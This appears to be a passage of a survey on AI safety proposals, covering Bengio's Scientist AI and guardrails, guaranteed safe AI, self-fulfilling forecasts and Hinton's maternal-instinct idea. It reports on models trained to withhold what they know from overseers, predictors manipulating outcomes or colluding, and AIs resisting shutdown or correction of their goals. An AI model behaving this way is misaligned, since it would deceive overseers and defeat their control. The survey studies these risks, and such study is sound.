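Some objections concerned the probabilities themselves, which Bengio still planned to approximate with a neural network. After his talk in December 2023, an audience member who worked on Bayesian inference at MIT told him that some people there didn't think this would work, because the network might encounter a kind of problem that wasn't in its training data. Bengio replied that neural networks are the best generalization machines we have, and that the whole point of being Bayesian was that the AI could reliably say "I don't know."

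Earlier results with such methods were not encouraging. According to the former CHAI researcher, the best way to measure a model's uncertainty in 2021 was either to ask the most capable language model for an estimate or to combine the answers of a few capable models, often about four, and both seemed to beat more elaborate Bayesian methods. A commenter recalled that the safety researcher Adam Gleave had tried a simple Bayesian method on one of DeepMind's large language models and it did no better than combining several models. The former CHAI researcher was not confident that Bengio would do better than somebody who fine-tuned a language model for the job.

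Greenblatt's theoretical reason was that training the same network several times from different random starting points is roughly like drawing several theories from the posterior. If so, an ordinary ensemble of such networks already does much of what Bengio wanted. But if each network is an independent draw, five networks have a 95 percent chance of missing a theory with a posterior probability of 1 percent, and it takes about 300 to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Greenblatt accepted that ensembles can't measure such small probabilities, but thought that theories like "harm whenever people are confused" would outweigh any useful ones at that level. A defender answered that a usable posterior would still be better than an ensemble, because people could choose how improbable a theory had to be before the AI ignored it. The defender agreed that Bengio would first have to make the computation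 practical.

Later evidence supports the suggestion to just ask a language model, at least when the model has no reason to hide anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses, then checked how much a single direct question revealed. For the best models, one stated probability captured over 90 percent of the predictive power of the full set of responses. Weaker models summarized their beliefs much less accurately. A good model's stated probability therefore usually matches how it behaves, though both could be wrong.

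ELK is about models that do have a reason to hide things. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained models to look for security flaws in software, and to cooperate when they thought their overseer knew the answer but withhold what they found when they thought the overseer didn't. The strongest of them resisted attempts to extract the answer much better than earlier test models had, and remained good at finding flaws. Because Finke trained the models to do this, the result doesn't show that models start hiding things by themselves, but it does show that a model can pass every check by an informed overseer and still withhold what it knows from an uninformed one.

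Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) also formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using diagrams of cause and effect to separate what a person can observe from what remains hidden and to define when an agent is honest. They still consider it a natural failure for a trained agent to answer as a human judge would. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is more hopeful, partly because earlier work had found information about truth inside language models without human labels. The method trains a model with overseers ranging from poor to good and tells it how good each one is. After training, people ask for the behavior that would satisfy an ideal overseer. This works only if the model correctly extends the pattern to an overseer it did not encounter in training.

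### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, between Bengio's essay and the paper with the theorems, he and Russell wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 13 others. They wanted AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justified high confidence in a system's safety, so regulators would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

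The proposed evidence has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. Bengio's guardrail is a rather weak kind of verifier, since it estimates a risk instead of proving its absence. Dalrymple, who was planning a research program on such guarantees for the British government, hoped for a proof that no plausible theory puts the probability of harm above the limit.

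A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model, and critics on LessWrong doubted that anybody could build an adequate one. Greenblatt thought that building a readable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does was "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of help from AIs. He borrowed an example from Roger, in which an AI writes a program that may contain a hidden security flaw. Certifying the program requires a world model that can distinguish flawed code from safe code, which probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. Caution doesn't help, because a model that can't tell the difference would have to forbid all code. Greenblatt also doubted that anyone could prove much about a model so large that it was hard even to run.

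A defender who had been skeptical of Bayesian methods until talking with Bengio replied that a world model needs to be good only at predicting what the specification mentions. Engineers, for example, prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modeling the climate. The defender's second example was proving that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Human opponents might miss a winning line. You could instead train a second network to predict the rules, which is much easier than learning to play well, estimate how often it errs, and then prove the result relative to those rules. If a prediction about the rules ever failed during play, you could shut the program down.

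Greenblatt agreed that such checks could be useful where suitable tools exist, but he couldn't think of a plausible case where a world model would greatly extend what people can check without itself being very smart. Another reader found the paper a useful guide to related work but said it was, "uncharitably", a reformulation of the problem.

The defender's most practical example was a detailed model of the human body, which might let people prove whether a new chemical was harmful to swallow. No such model existed, but the defender thought AI tools might help build one fairly soon. Such a model would be very valuable for an AI that only designs drugs. A general agent that can also send emails, write programs and hire people is much harder to certify, because the world model would have to predict how everyone else responds.

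## The 2025 Scientist AI paper and the dispute over agency

In February 2025, Bengio combined his AI scientist and his guardrail into one research plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it, and argued that the system would be safe mainly because it would not be an agent. Forum readers who liked the plan still doubted that anyone can draw the line between agents and other systems clearly enough to rely on it.

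### The design and its uses

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model uses data to generate theories about what causes what. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, such as "Will this patient recover?" and "yes", and outputs only the probability that the answer is right. It calculates that probability by averaging the predictions of the theories, as in Bengio's 2023 essay.

Bengio and colleagues think it takes much less data to learn how the world works than to learn directly how to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well requires a large neural network. Because AlphaGo had the rules, it could generate as many practice games as its developers' computing power allowed. The inference machine would likewise practice on imaginary cases generated from the world model's theories, and with more practice it should come closer to the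 one correct probability for each question. Researchers had so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

In the meantime, the team would fine-tune an existing language model to explain how a request might cause harm. Such a model has learned to imitate people and may have picked up their goals, so they wanted to train the eventual system from scratch.

Researchers could use the system to choose experiments. They can measure the information an experiment provides in bits, and learning which of two equally likely theories is true provides one bit. Suppose one theory gives a patient a 90 percent chance of recovering on an antibiotic and the other gives 30 percent. Treating one patient then provides about 0.3 bits on average. A laboratory test that identifies the cause with certainty provides the full bit, so the system would suggest it more often. People would run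 the test, add the result to the data, and ask the system again.

The system could also serve as a guardrail on agents. It would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and one forum critic pointed out that a smarter agent could probably fool it about the purpose of an action.

Scientist AI could also help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrustworthy agent helping with this work might hide flaws in its designs. Bengio and colleagues thought humanity might need a safe agent to defend itself against a rogue one, so they did not propose giving up agents forever.

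### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to carry out the plan. In its launch statement of 3 June 2025, LawZero (2025) said it chose this structure to protect its work from market and government pressures that might compromise safety. It had more than 15 researchers and, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025), $30 million in backing.

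Tallinn, one of the donors, had warned Karnofsky in 2011 that a trivial program could turn an oracle into something deadly. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to over 200 staff.

### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio and colleagues say agency combines affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, and intelligence means acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralyzed, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances.

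A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities that a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers penalize mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

According to the paper, an AI needs all three ingredients to escape human control in the ways it warns about, so removing one would prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and, as a backup, very few affordances, since it can only output probabilities. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one to the next.

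In his revised 2023 essay, Bengio called the question-answering network the "AI Agent" because people could use it to pursue goals. In 2025 he classified a similar network as non-agentic and treated turning it into an agent as misuse or an accident.

### The argument on LessWrong

A member of Bengio's team posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong. The main critic there, a user called Raymond D, was excited by the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A network trained to classify chess moves by quality would have no goals by the paper's definition. But a program that plays the network's highest-rated move would turn it into a chess-playing agent without changing the network.

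Raymond D also doubted that a powerful system would remain unaware of its own situation, because a system that forms theories about the world will probably form some about itself. And if several theories fit the data but give different answers, a superintelligent system might choose among them without anyone noticing. In principle the design rules this out, because the inference machine averages the theories instead of choosing one. But a real network only approximates the average, and people may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer is an approximation error or the system's choice.

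In the LessWrong thread *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the team member who had posted the summary replied with their own argument, not Bengio's. They said training is more likely to produce an agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, if those outcomes lie far in the future, and if the system constantly acts and sees the results. At one end of this spectrum is a system trained over many years to raise a company's stock price, taking many actions a second. If it becomes competent at all, it is almost certainly a powerful agent. Language models trained by reward on shorter tasks are far from that end. At the other end is a system scored only on its answers, not on what they cause. An agent might still appear there by accident, but the poster saw no reason to think this was equally likely everywhere on the spectrum.

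Raymond D accepted that agency is a matter of degree and guessed that Bengio's measures would all reduce it somewhat, but expected them to stop working once a system had superhuman abilities. Raymond D argued that a system that predicts agents over long periods will learn how they achieve their goals. One that predicts deceptive agents might draw an analogy to itself, and a good enough predictor would also learn how to get around most safeguards.

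A system can know how to deceive people without having a reason to, and the poster's spectrum is about where such a reason might come from. The two mainly disagreed about how easily that knowledge would lead to deception, and neither had experiments that could settle the question.

Another commenter objected to the spectrum itself. It may show that one method produces less agency than another for the same computing power, but people who want to cure cancer care about reaching a certain level of ability. Since agency is useful, the safer method may need much more computing power to reach that level, and the extra power could bring the agency back.

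In an invented example, ordinary training reaches the required ability with one unit of computing power and has a 20 percent chance of producing a dangerous agent. For a pure predictor, each unit carries an independent risk of 0.1 percent. If the predictor needs 10 units, its total risk is about 1 percent. At about 220 units, it is as risky as ordinary training, and at 1,000 units its risk is about 63 percent. The commenter suspected that finding the real numbers might take experiments.

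Bengio and colleagues instead expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities. Their argument is about the answers a perfectly trained network would give. It doesn't rule out a hidden agent in a network that isn't yet perfectly trained, so it doesn't fully answer the commenter.

A blunter commenter wrote that anyone who planned to act on the system's advice in any way had made it an agent. The poster answered that powerful agents are worrying because they choose outputs that will cause a particular outcome, even if people try to prevent it. Suppose a hospital will stop a drug trial if the estimated chance of a cure falls below 50 percent. If the true estimate is 40 percent, an agent whose goal is to continue the trial will still report at least 50 percent, while a truthful oracle will report 40 percent even though the hospital will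 then stop the trial.

This is a good answer to the claim that any useful oracle is as much an agent as any other system. The poster agreed that people could still turn an oracle into an agent by running it in a loop, and deliberately set aside the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank's depositors read an AI's forecast of a bank run. If the forecast is below 30 percent, they stay calm, and the true chance of a run is 5 percent. If it is 30 percent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the true chance is 95 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent would both be accurate. An AI that aims only to be accurate could give either, and its choice largely decides whether there is a run.

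An AI trained for accuracy may even score better by causing the run. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the AI forecasts *p*, its average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.0475 for either forecast in the bank example, so the AI has no reason to prefer one. But if panic made a run 99 percent certain, the average penalty for forecasting 99 percent would be only 0.0099, and an AI that chose its forecast to minimize the penalty would cause the run.

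Sometimes no forecast is accurate, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives patients extra care when an AI forecasts their risk of death to be above 70 percent. For one type of patient, extra care reduces the risk from 90 percent to 20 percent. A forecast of 90 percent is therefore far too high, because the patient gets the care, and a forecast of 20 percent is far too low, because the patient doesn't. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is exactly 70 percent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, so the AI gets its best score when these patients are left with a 90 percent risk of death.

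An AI can do this on purpose only if it takes its own influence into account, and ordinary training on past records doesn't reward that. Hudson lists several ways it could happen anyway. An AI might learn to search for whichever prediction will get the best score. Competition might favor AIs whose predictions come true, including AIs that help make their own predictions come true. Or an AI trained on records it couldn't affect might behave differently once people start acting on its answers.

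### Predicting as if the system did not exist

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the AI did not exist, or if somebody deleted its answer before anyone read it. In the bank example, if people would stay calm without a forecast, the only accurate answer is 5 percent. In the hospital example it is 90 percent, so the doctors correctly learn that the patient needs help. A second copy of the AI could then estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm.

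But once the doctors provide extra care, the patient's real risk is no longer 90 percent. A forum critic objected that people want predictions so they can use them, and this method predicts only what would happen in a world without the predictor. In that world, the AI's chips, electricity and staff would be doing other things. A LessWrong commenter had described a more serious version of this problem in 2012. If governments and businesses came to depend on a predictor, it might answer every question by forecasting the economic crash that its absence would cause.

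The method also fails if the imagined situation contradicts what the AI has learned. The probability of a run given some condition is the probability of both, divided by the probability of the condition. If the AI gives the condition a probability of zero, it has to divide zero by zero, and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail reject questions that assume impossible or extremely improbable conditions.

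Doctors could avoid much of the distortion by asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But Hudson shows that this can also reward the AI for a false forecast. Under the squared penalty, the average penalty for an honest forecast is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if not. The AI therefore gets a better score if it persuades the doctors to withhold extra care, which it can do by forecasting a risk above 90 percent with that care. The doctors then don't discover that the forecast was false, because they never provide the extra care.

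Hudson proves that competition between predictors can remove this incentive. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's. If both forecast honestly, each gets zero whichever treatment the doctors choose, so neither gains by influencing the choice. In toy environment experiments, this kind of training could also eliminate manipulation that a model had already learned.

Raymond D thought the paper's remedy would fail if AIs colluded. One AI could assume nobody would read its answers and still shape them to help a second AI, which could do the same in return. In an earlier discussion of oracles, a LessWrong user had suggested that every oracle should assume none of them gives any answers. This removes one way for them to cooperate, but it makes the imagined world even less like the real one. Competition for scores helps prevent collusion only if a good score is all the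 AIs want.

### Whether predictors acquire goals

Longtime researchers had worried about this before Bengio did. LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* notes that very few of an oracle's possible beliefs are correct. Some process has to select the correct ones, and that process can itself count as having a goal. More computing power would help an oracle pursue this goal, so it might find that it could answer a question better by turning everything outside its box into computers. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early forum criticism of oracles, describes a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions that take few resources to answer.

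In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published a classification that separated oracles with goals from question-answering systems without them. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals. But the classification also included an argument that even a system without goals might behave as if it had one. A powerful enough predictor will include itself in its model of the world, so its most accurate predictions may be ones that come true partly because it made them.

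Defenders of predictors reply that developers usually train them on past observations, which no prediction can change. If part of the network gives up some accuracy now to make the world easier to predict later, training only penalizes the error and so weakens that part. Critics answer that a clever system might predict honestly throughout training and start influencing people only afterwards. The defenders reply that it would first have to pass through less capable stages, in which it sometimes misjudged whether it was still in training, and training would correct those mistakes.

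*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post about training on historical data, explains why this reply isn't conclusive. An oracle is "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its predictions and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. Both kinds can do equally well on the historical data, so developers can't tell from a good score which kind they have.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect the harmless kind. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, so it starts with a much lower probability. Secret planning would also use computing power that the network needs for prediction, making its answers less accurate. They admit that both reasons need more research. The first applies most clearly to the written theories in the world model, not to what a neural network learns internally. The second weakens as developers add computing power, because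 a network with plenty to spare can plan without predicting much worse.

### Learning causes without acting

A LessWrong writer doubted that Scientist AI could do science at all. Bengio wants it to learn causes, but he would train it on conditional probabilities, which by themselves only show what tends to happen together. The writer argued that a system can't find the correct causes without acting on the world or making assumptions about causes.

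For instance, suppose storms follow 90 percent of the days when a barometer's needle falls and 10 percent of other days. One theory is that the falling needle causes storms, and another is that low air pressure causes both. Both theories can fit the weather records equally well, so more such records won't decide between them. But if somebody pushes the needle down by hand on an ordinary day, the first theory predicts a 90 percent chance of a storm, while the second predicts that the chance won't change.

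A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The writer answered that the order of events wouldn't help much, and that an AI relying on human descriptions would be indexing existing knowledge instead of doing science. The barometer is an example of the problem with relying on the order of events, since its needle falls before the storm arrives but doesn't cause it.

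The objection is weaker against the actual plan, because the AI can suggest that somebody push the needle, and it can then learn from the result. It can also learn from the huge number of interventions already described in the scientific literature.

Having the AI suggest experiments creates a problem for the claim that it isn't an agent, because its suggestions affect the data it receives later. This is a slow version of the feedback between system and world that the LessWrong poster had associated with agency. Bengio and colleagues recognize that an AI choosing informative experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. To prevent this, they again propose having it reason about a world that its own computations can't affect.

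### Bengio's change of emphasis

By 2026, Bengio no longer presented the absence of agency as the central idea. When Wiblin suggested that the design might be more compatible with agency than people had realized, Bengio agreed and said his explanation "could have been better". His talks had focused on predictors without agency or hidden goals.

The title of a talk he gave at a major machine learning conference, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, also leaves room for agency that people can control. The 2025 paper had already hinted at this. It suggested that a guardrail might offer stronger guarantees if developers also restricted the design of the agent it checked, and it proposed starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent.

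## Hinton's maternal instincts proposal

Unlike Bengio, who hoped to make AI safe by giving it no goals of its own, Hinton wants developers to build one in. At an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep much smarter machines submissive. He proposed that developers instead give them "maternal instincts", so that they would still care about people after surpassing them. The proposal builds on a remark he made in 2015, when he mentioned a baby controlling its mother as an exception to the rule that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.

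The replies concern whether care is a better aim than obedience, whether anyone knows how to build it into a machine, and whether people should want to live under such a machine's care.

### The mother and the baby

Hinton starts from instrumental convergence. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that he told the conference smart AIs would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. That December he explained his reasoning more fully to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He doesn't trust a kill switch, because an AI that can only talk could persuade the person in charge of the switch that shutting it down would make the electricity fail and the world starve. He concludes that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so people have to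 make sure it doesn't want to.

Hinton thinks the heads of technology companies picture AI as a brilliant executive assistant. They imagine saying "make it so", like the captain in Star Trek, and taking the credit. He considers this hopeless once the assistant is much smarter than the boss. The only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. That control took a huge amount of evolution to develop. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it.

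An AI that could rewrite its own code could remove such an instinct. Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their concern for their children because they know the children would suffer. If one AI mother went rogue, he expects the other AI mothers to restrain it. He told Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months, that others had thought of it before, and that he had not read all the literature.

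Longtime researchers had already argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would usually have reason to protect its goals. But this applies to every goal, including a slightly wrong one. If developers build in a faulty kind of care, the AI will resist having it corrected for the same reason that a good mother refuses to stop caring. An AI could also lose the instinct by accident while trying to keep it. If each redesign carries a 1 percent risk of this, the chance that the instinct survives 100 redesigns is about 37 percent.

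The other AI mothers would help if none of them was far ahead of the rest. Bengio's main worry about relying on friendly AIs was that a rogue AI might be far ahead of them.

### Care or obedience

Obedience lets people correct their mistakes, but it may fail when the machine can outwit them. Care doesn't depend on people staying in charge, but if developers get it wrong, they may have no second chance. Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction in his reply to Russell. Steven Byrnes, whose research comes closest to a technical version of Hinton's idea, makes a similar distinction between "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI", which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)

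Some critics wanted neither to dominate AI nor to give it maternal instincts. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the alignment company Softmax, told the Las Vegas conference that people should build collaborative relationships with AIs. A LessWrong user who described herself as a mother of two and an outsider to the field made a similar argument. She agreed with Hinton that people should stop looking for ways to dominate AI, but she wanted an AI that could build trust with people and repair it after a failure.

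One commenter doubted that her proposal was any safer. People restrain one another partly because they have roughly equal power, and an AI far stronger than everyone else would need superhuman restraint to honor a partnership it could abandon without harming itself. The commenter suspected that a master-servant relationship, though wrong between people, might be the safest one between people and machines. Its main danger would be people using obedient machines to harm themselves, such as by retreating into endless artificial pleasure.

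Hinton's case for care is strongest if obedience will fail, and his argument about persuasion gives some reason to expect that. But he told Zhao that he was confused by talk of aligning AI with human values, because people's values conflict. He compared the task to drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles to each other. Maternal care has the same difficulty, because an AI that cared equally about everyone would still have to choose between people who want opposite things.

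### A wish without a method

Egan (2025), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reported for CNN that Hinton admitted it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically. Hinton has not supplied a method since, though he came closest in the interview with Zhao, where he suggested choosing training data more carefully. He said he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and he thought developers should stop training models on them, but he said this would not solve the whole problem. He also suggested that research institutes in different countries could test ways of making AIs not want to take over, and share what worked without revealing how their best models were built.

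In the spring of 2026 he repeated the proposal in Toronto and, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, called it "the best I can do here, so far". That October, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that can change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which relayed a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Ten months earlier he had sounded surer that it would last. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

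One forum reader called offering maternal instinct as a solution "a failure to think the next thought", but said they would feel much better about humanity's prospects if anyone knew how to do what Hinton suggested. Another objected to choosing an aim because it sounds admirable. A third imagined a world in which the leading Confucian scholars debate how to give their AI filial piety.

Hinton's critics agree with him more than their replies suggest. He calls for research on how to give AI maternal instincts, and they would welcome that ability. They object to treating the choice of instinct as the hard part, because nobody can reliably give a powerful AI any chosen motive.

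*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at most simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. But if hormones mainly carry signals that make some outcomes rewarding, a program might do the same job without them. To find out, researchers would have to identify those signals and what triggers them.

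### How sympathy might work in the brain

Byrnes has been trying to do this for years, as a possible remedy for the ruthlessness he expects of AIs trained by reward. He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains logic specified by the genes. The second part supplies the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and also produces social instincts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first posted in 2024 and revised as a preprint in May 2026, he aims to describe those instincts precisely enough to write them as readable pseudocode that brain cells could plausibly carry out.

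The main obstacle is what he calls the symbol grounding problem. A person learns concepts after birth, and the brain stores them as patterns with no labels that the genes could refer to. The genes therefore cannot directly encode a rule such as "feel good when your friend wins a trophy". Yet people do feel good when this happens, so something must connect the learned idea to the inborn reward.

Byrnes begins his explanation with the example of a spider. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for one hiding behind the sofa. If the detector alone controlled the brain's punishment signal, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would learn not to worry about a spider you can't see. He thinks the brain avoids this by learning to predict when the detector will fire and letting the prediction itself trigger real punishment, so that merely believing the spider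 is nearby is unpleasant. In the same way, a circuit that first responds to a friend who is present can come to respond to the thought of a friend who is far away.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that a single "compassion / spite circuit" produces four kinds of reward. The kind a person feels depends on whether the circuit classifies someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

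| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy: I want them happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes shows that sympathy, the seemingly obvious thing to copy into an AI, works poorly by itself. Suppose that seeing a friend suffer lowers someone's reward by 10 points, and that helping would end the suffering but take enough effort to lower it by 3. Helping leaves the person at −3, while looking away and thinking of something else leaves them at 0, so a mind driven only by sympathy learns to look away. If the prospect of being admired for kindness adds 5 points, helping is worth 2 and becomes the better choice. The numbers are invented, but Byrnes does think that the desire for approval is part of why people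 ever attend to a suffering friend.

People can also escape the discomfort by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. A machine that copied only the sympathy might learn to do the same. Sympathy also responds to how someone seems to be doing, so an AI might be satisfied by people who merely looked happy, much as a false camera picture would satisfy the AI guarding the diamond.

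Strong sympathy can be dangerous too. By itself, it gives people a reason to put the unhappy into a machine that simulates a pleasant life, or to slip a magical antidepressant into their drinks, whatever they say they want. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually stops people from doing such things. His account thus offers a mechanism for the problem raised in one of the main forum objections to Hinton, that developers would have to instill exactly the right kind of care, since possessive care is so similar to it.

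A commenter on a mother's LessWrong post thought a healthy mother's attitude might not be a terrible thing to build into an AI, but that a small error could produce a narcissist who uses the child for her own gratification. The mother had written that the instinct can turn into domination disguised as care, and that on some nights it gives way to exhaustion. Another commenter replied that designers could leave out the exhaustion, but thought her case was stronger than she realized, because mothers hold their babies, look at them and shape what they will come to value, whether or not the babies want it.

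### What Byrnes's work still lacks

The brain circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes also lists love as a separate drive, outside the scope of his essay on sympathy, so the most developed technical work related to Hinton's proposal has yet to explain a mother's love for her child. In a note added to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he reports good progress since writing the essay but says much remains to be done. He claims only that understanding social instincts would probably be useful for safe AI, and says he is not presenting a plan for building it. He expects the process by which an AI acquires its motives to be messy, and he is still trying to make the result easier to predict.

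One reader asked whether human social instincts ever make people kind to something very different and much weaker. Byrnes answered that dogs can be kind to people and goats, and he doubted that the instinct depends on similarity. This helps Hinton's proposal, because an AI would not have to mistake people for its own kind to care about them. But instincts that extend so easily can also attach to the wrong thing. Another reader pointed out that puppies and baby rabbits readily trigger human parental feelings. An AI with a copied instinct might likewise prefer to look after something other than people.

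A half-finished copy of social instincts might be worse than none. One commenter feared that a developer would take a published reward function for them, assume nothing else was needed, and create a hellish future. Byrnes replied by asking what kind of AI people would get if nobody did the work.

Other people can test and improve Byrnes's research, which gives it one advantage over Hinton's proposal. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay by another researcher who draws on Byrnes, argues that AI developers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored which training signals to use. If so, there may be better signals than today's rewards, though that doesn't mean a safe one is within reach.

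### Life as the baby

Hinton told Zhao that technology leaders would dislike his model because it makes people the babies. According to BetaKit, one of his slides in Toronto said that AI mothers should want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, rejected this view of people the day after his Las Vegas speech. She told CNN that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency. Boran also objected to how the model portrays mothers, because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build the machines.

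The commenter who worried about narcissistic care also thought that even a perfect AI mother would turn adults into infants, which didn't seem the best way for humanity to spend its entire future. Human mothers usually look after their children so that they can eventually manage alone, but under Hinton's proposal people would never catch up with the AI.

Another commenter, playing devil's advocate, said that house cats had come closest to aligning a far more intelligent creature, largely by exploiting people's maternal instincts. The example supports Hinton's proposal because it shows the instinct working across species. Many pet cats live comfortably, but their owners decide where they live, what they eat and whether they have kittens.

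Hinton answers that the alternative is worse. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", he said in Las Vegas. Most people would presumably prefer comfortable dependence to extinction, but developers who could build reliable maternal care would probably have other options too. One forum commenter suggested an AI that helps only with problems people can't solve themselves, and teaches them to solve more. The same commenter proposed training AIs to help weaker AIs, hoping the habit would extend to humans. This is untested, but developers could run the experiment, whereas the maternal instinct proposal doesn't include one they could run.

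## The 2026 safety case for Scientist AI

Unlike Hinton, who had an aim but no method, Bengio had a method, and he spent late 2025 and early 2026 trying to prove that it would be safe. In January, Goldman reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest* (2026) that this work had shifted Bengio's outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". On 2 July, LawZero released the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper by a team Bengio led. LawZero said in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that under clearly stated conditions, training has an extremely small chance of producing a dangerous system.

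The proof concerns the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the data, and the Predictor also estimates how likely those are to be true.

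### Who said what

Bengio thinks today's models acquire unwanted goals from both main stages of their training. Rewards teach them to please people, and imitating human text passes on human drives. As evidence for the effect of imitation, he told Wiblin that some models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he finds this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but "very clear" as something a human would do.

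His team therefore trains the Predictor on records that software has first put into one of two forms, rather than training it to continue human text. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a statement that somebody said something, with the source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI SAFETY* that if a company states that its product is safe, the record is evidence that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question.

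Whenever a record says that somebody claimed *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give that explanation a probability. The Predictor therefore gets practice at judging facts even in subjects such as history and psychology, where the data consist almost entirely of what people have said.

People still have to decide which statements count as facts. The team treats most scientific theories as claims, so that the Predictor can depart from the current consensus, but lets designers enter some scientific statements as facts. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although scientists inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. A wrong entry could do a lot of damage, because the Predictor accepts recorded facts without weighing them against other evidence.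 The team expects such errors to be rare and recommends checks on the data.

### A thousand texts about a flat Earth

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model learns to repeat the claim unless later training corrects it, and each additional copy makes the correction harder. Scientist AI should learn more about the people who write such text without agreeing with them.

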